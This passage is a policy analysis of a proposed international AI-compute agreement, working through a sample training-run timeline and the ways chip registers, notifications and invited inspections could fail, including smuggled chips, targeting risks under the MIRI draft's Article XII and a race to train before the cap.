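Suppose the developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the government notifies other states on day 30. Training can begin on day 60 and would take about 46 days on 50,000 H100s, ending around day 106. The other governments know about the run in advance but have no right to stop it.

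On day 120 they receive the register and can check that a site of this size could have completed the run in the time stated, but they cannot rule out a second, secret run. In the other 74 days the same chips could have performed another 3.2 × 10^26 operations, and the register does not show whether the chips were training a model, serving customers or idle. The trial inspection would help rule out a second run only if the inspectors saw records for the whole period.

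### Where the plan could fail

The arrangement is most likely to fail on its first day, because the United States has no general federal law requiring notice of training runs, and its government could postpone that duty and the register until Congress acted. China would then have a good reason to postpone them too. Drafters could set a deadline for each government to send the missing law to its legislature, but they cannot make the legislature pass it.

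Some governments might also leave chips out of the register. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If China registered them, it would reveal purchases that broke American export controls, and the United States could use this to close the smuggling routes. An agreement not to use registers for export enforcement would make an honest declaration more likely. American officials may find that very hard to accept, since they would be giving up evidence of crimes.

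A rival could also use a register to choose targets. This is a particular problem with the MIRI draft, because its Article XII authorises cyber operations and military attacks on facilities that states believe are developing superintelligence. Governments that apply the register early should state that they are not applying Article XII with it. Rivals probably already know where the largest sites are, so details about ownership, chip types and network connections would pose the greater risk.

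Inspections by invitation could be misleading. A government would naturally invite foreign inspectors to a cooperative company's best-run data centre and keep them away from the others, so other states should not treat a successful visit as evidence that the host is complying elsewhere.

Finally, companies might hurry to train their largest models before the cap took effect. The notices would reveal this rush but not slow it, and might encourage it by showing each developer's government what its rivals were planning. To limit the damage, the MIRI draft restricts further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. That would make them harder to improve, but it would not remove a dangerous model that a company had already trained.
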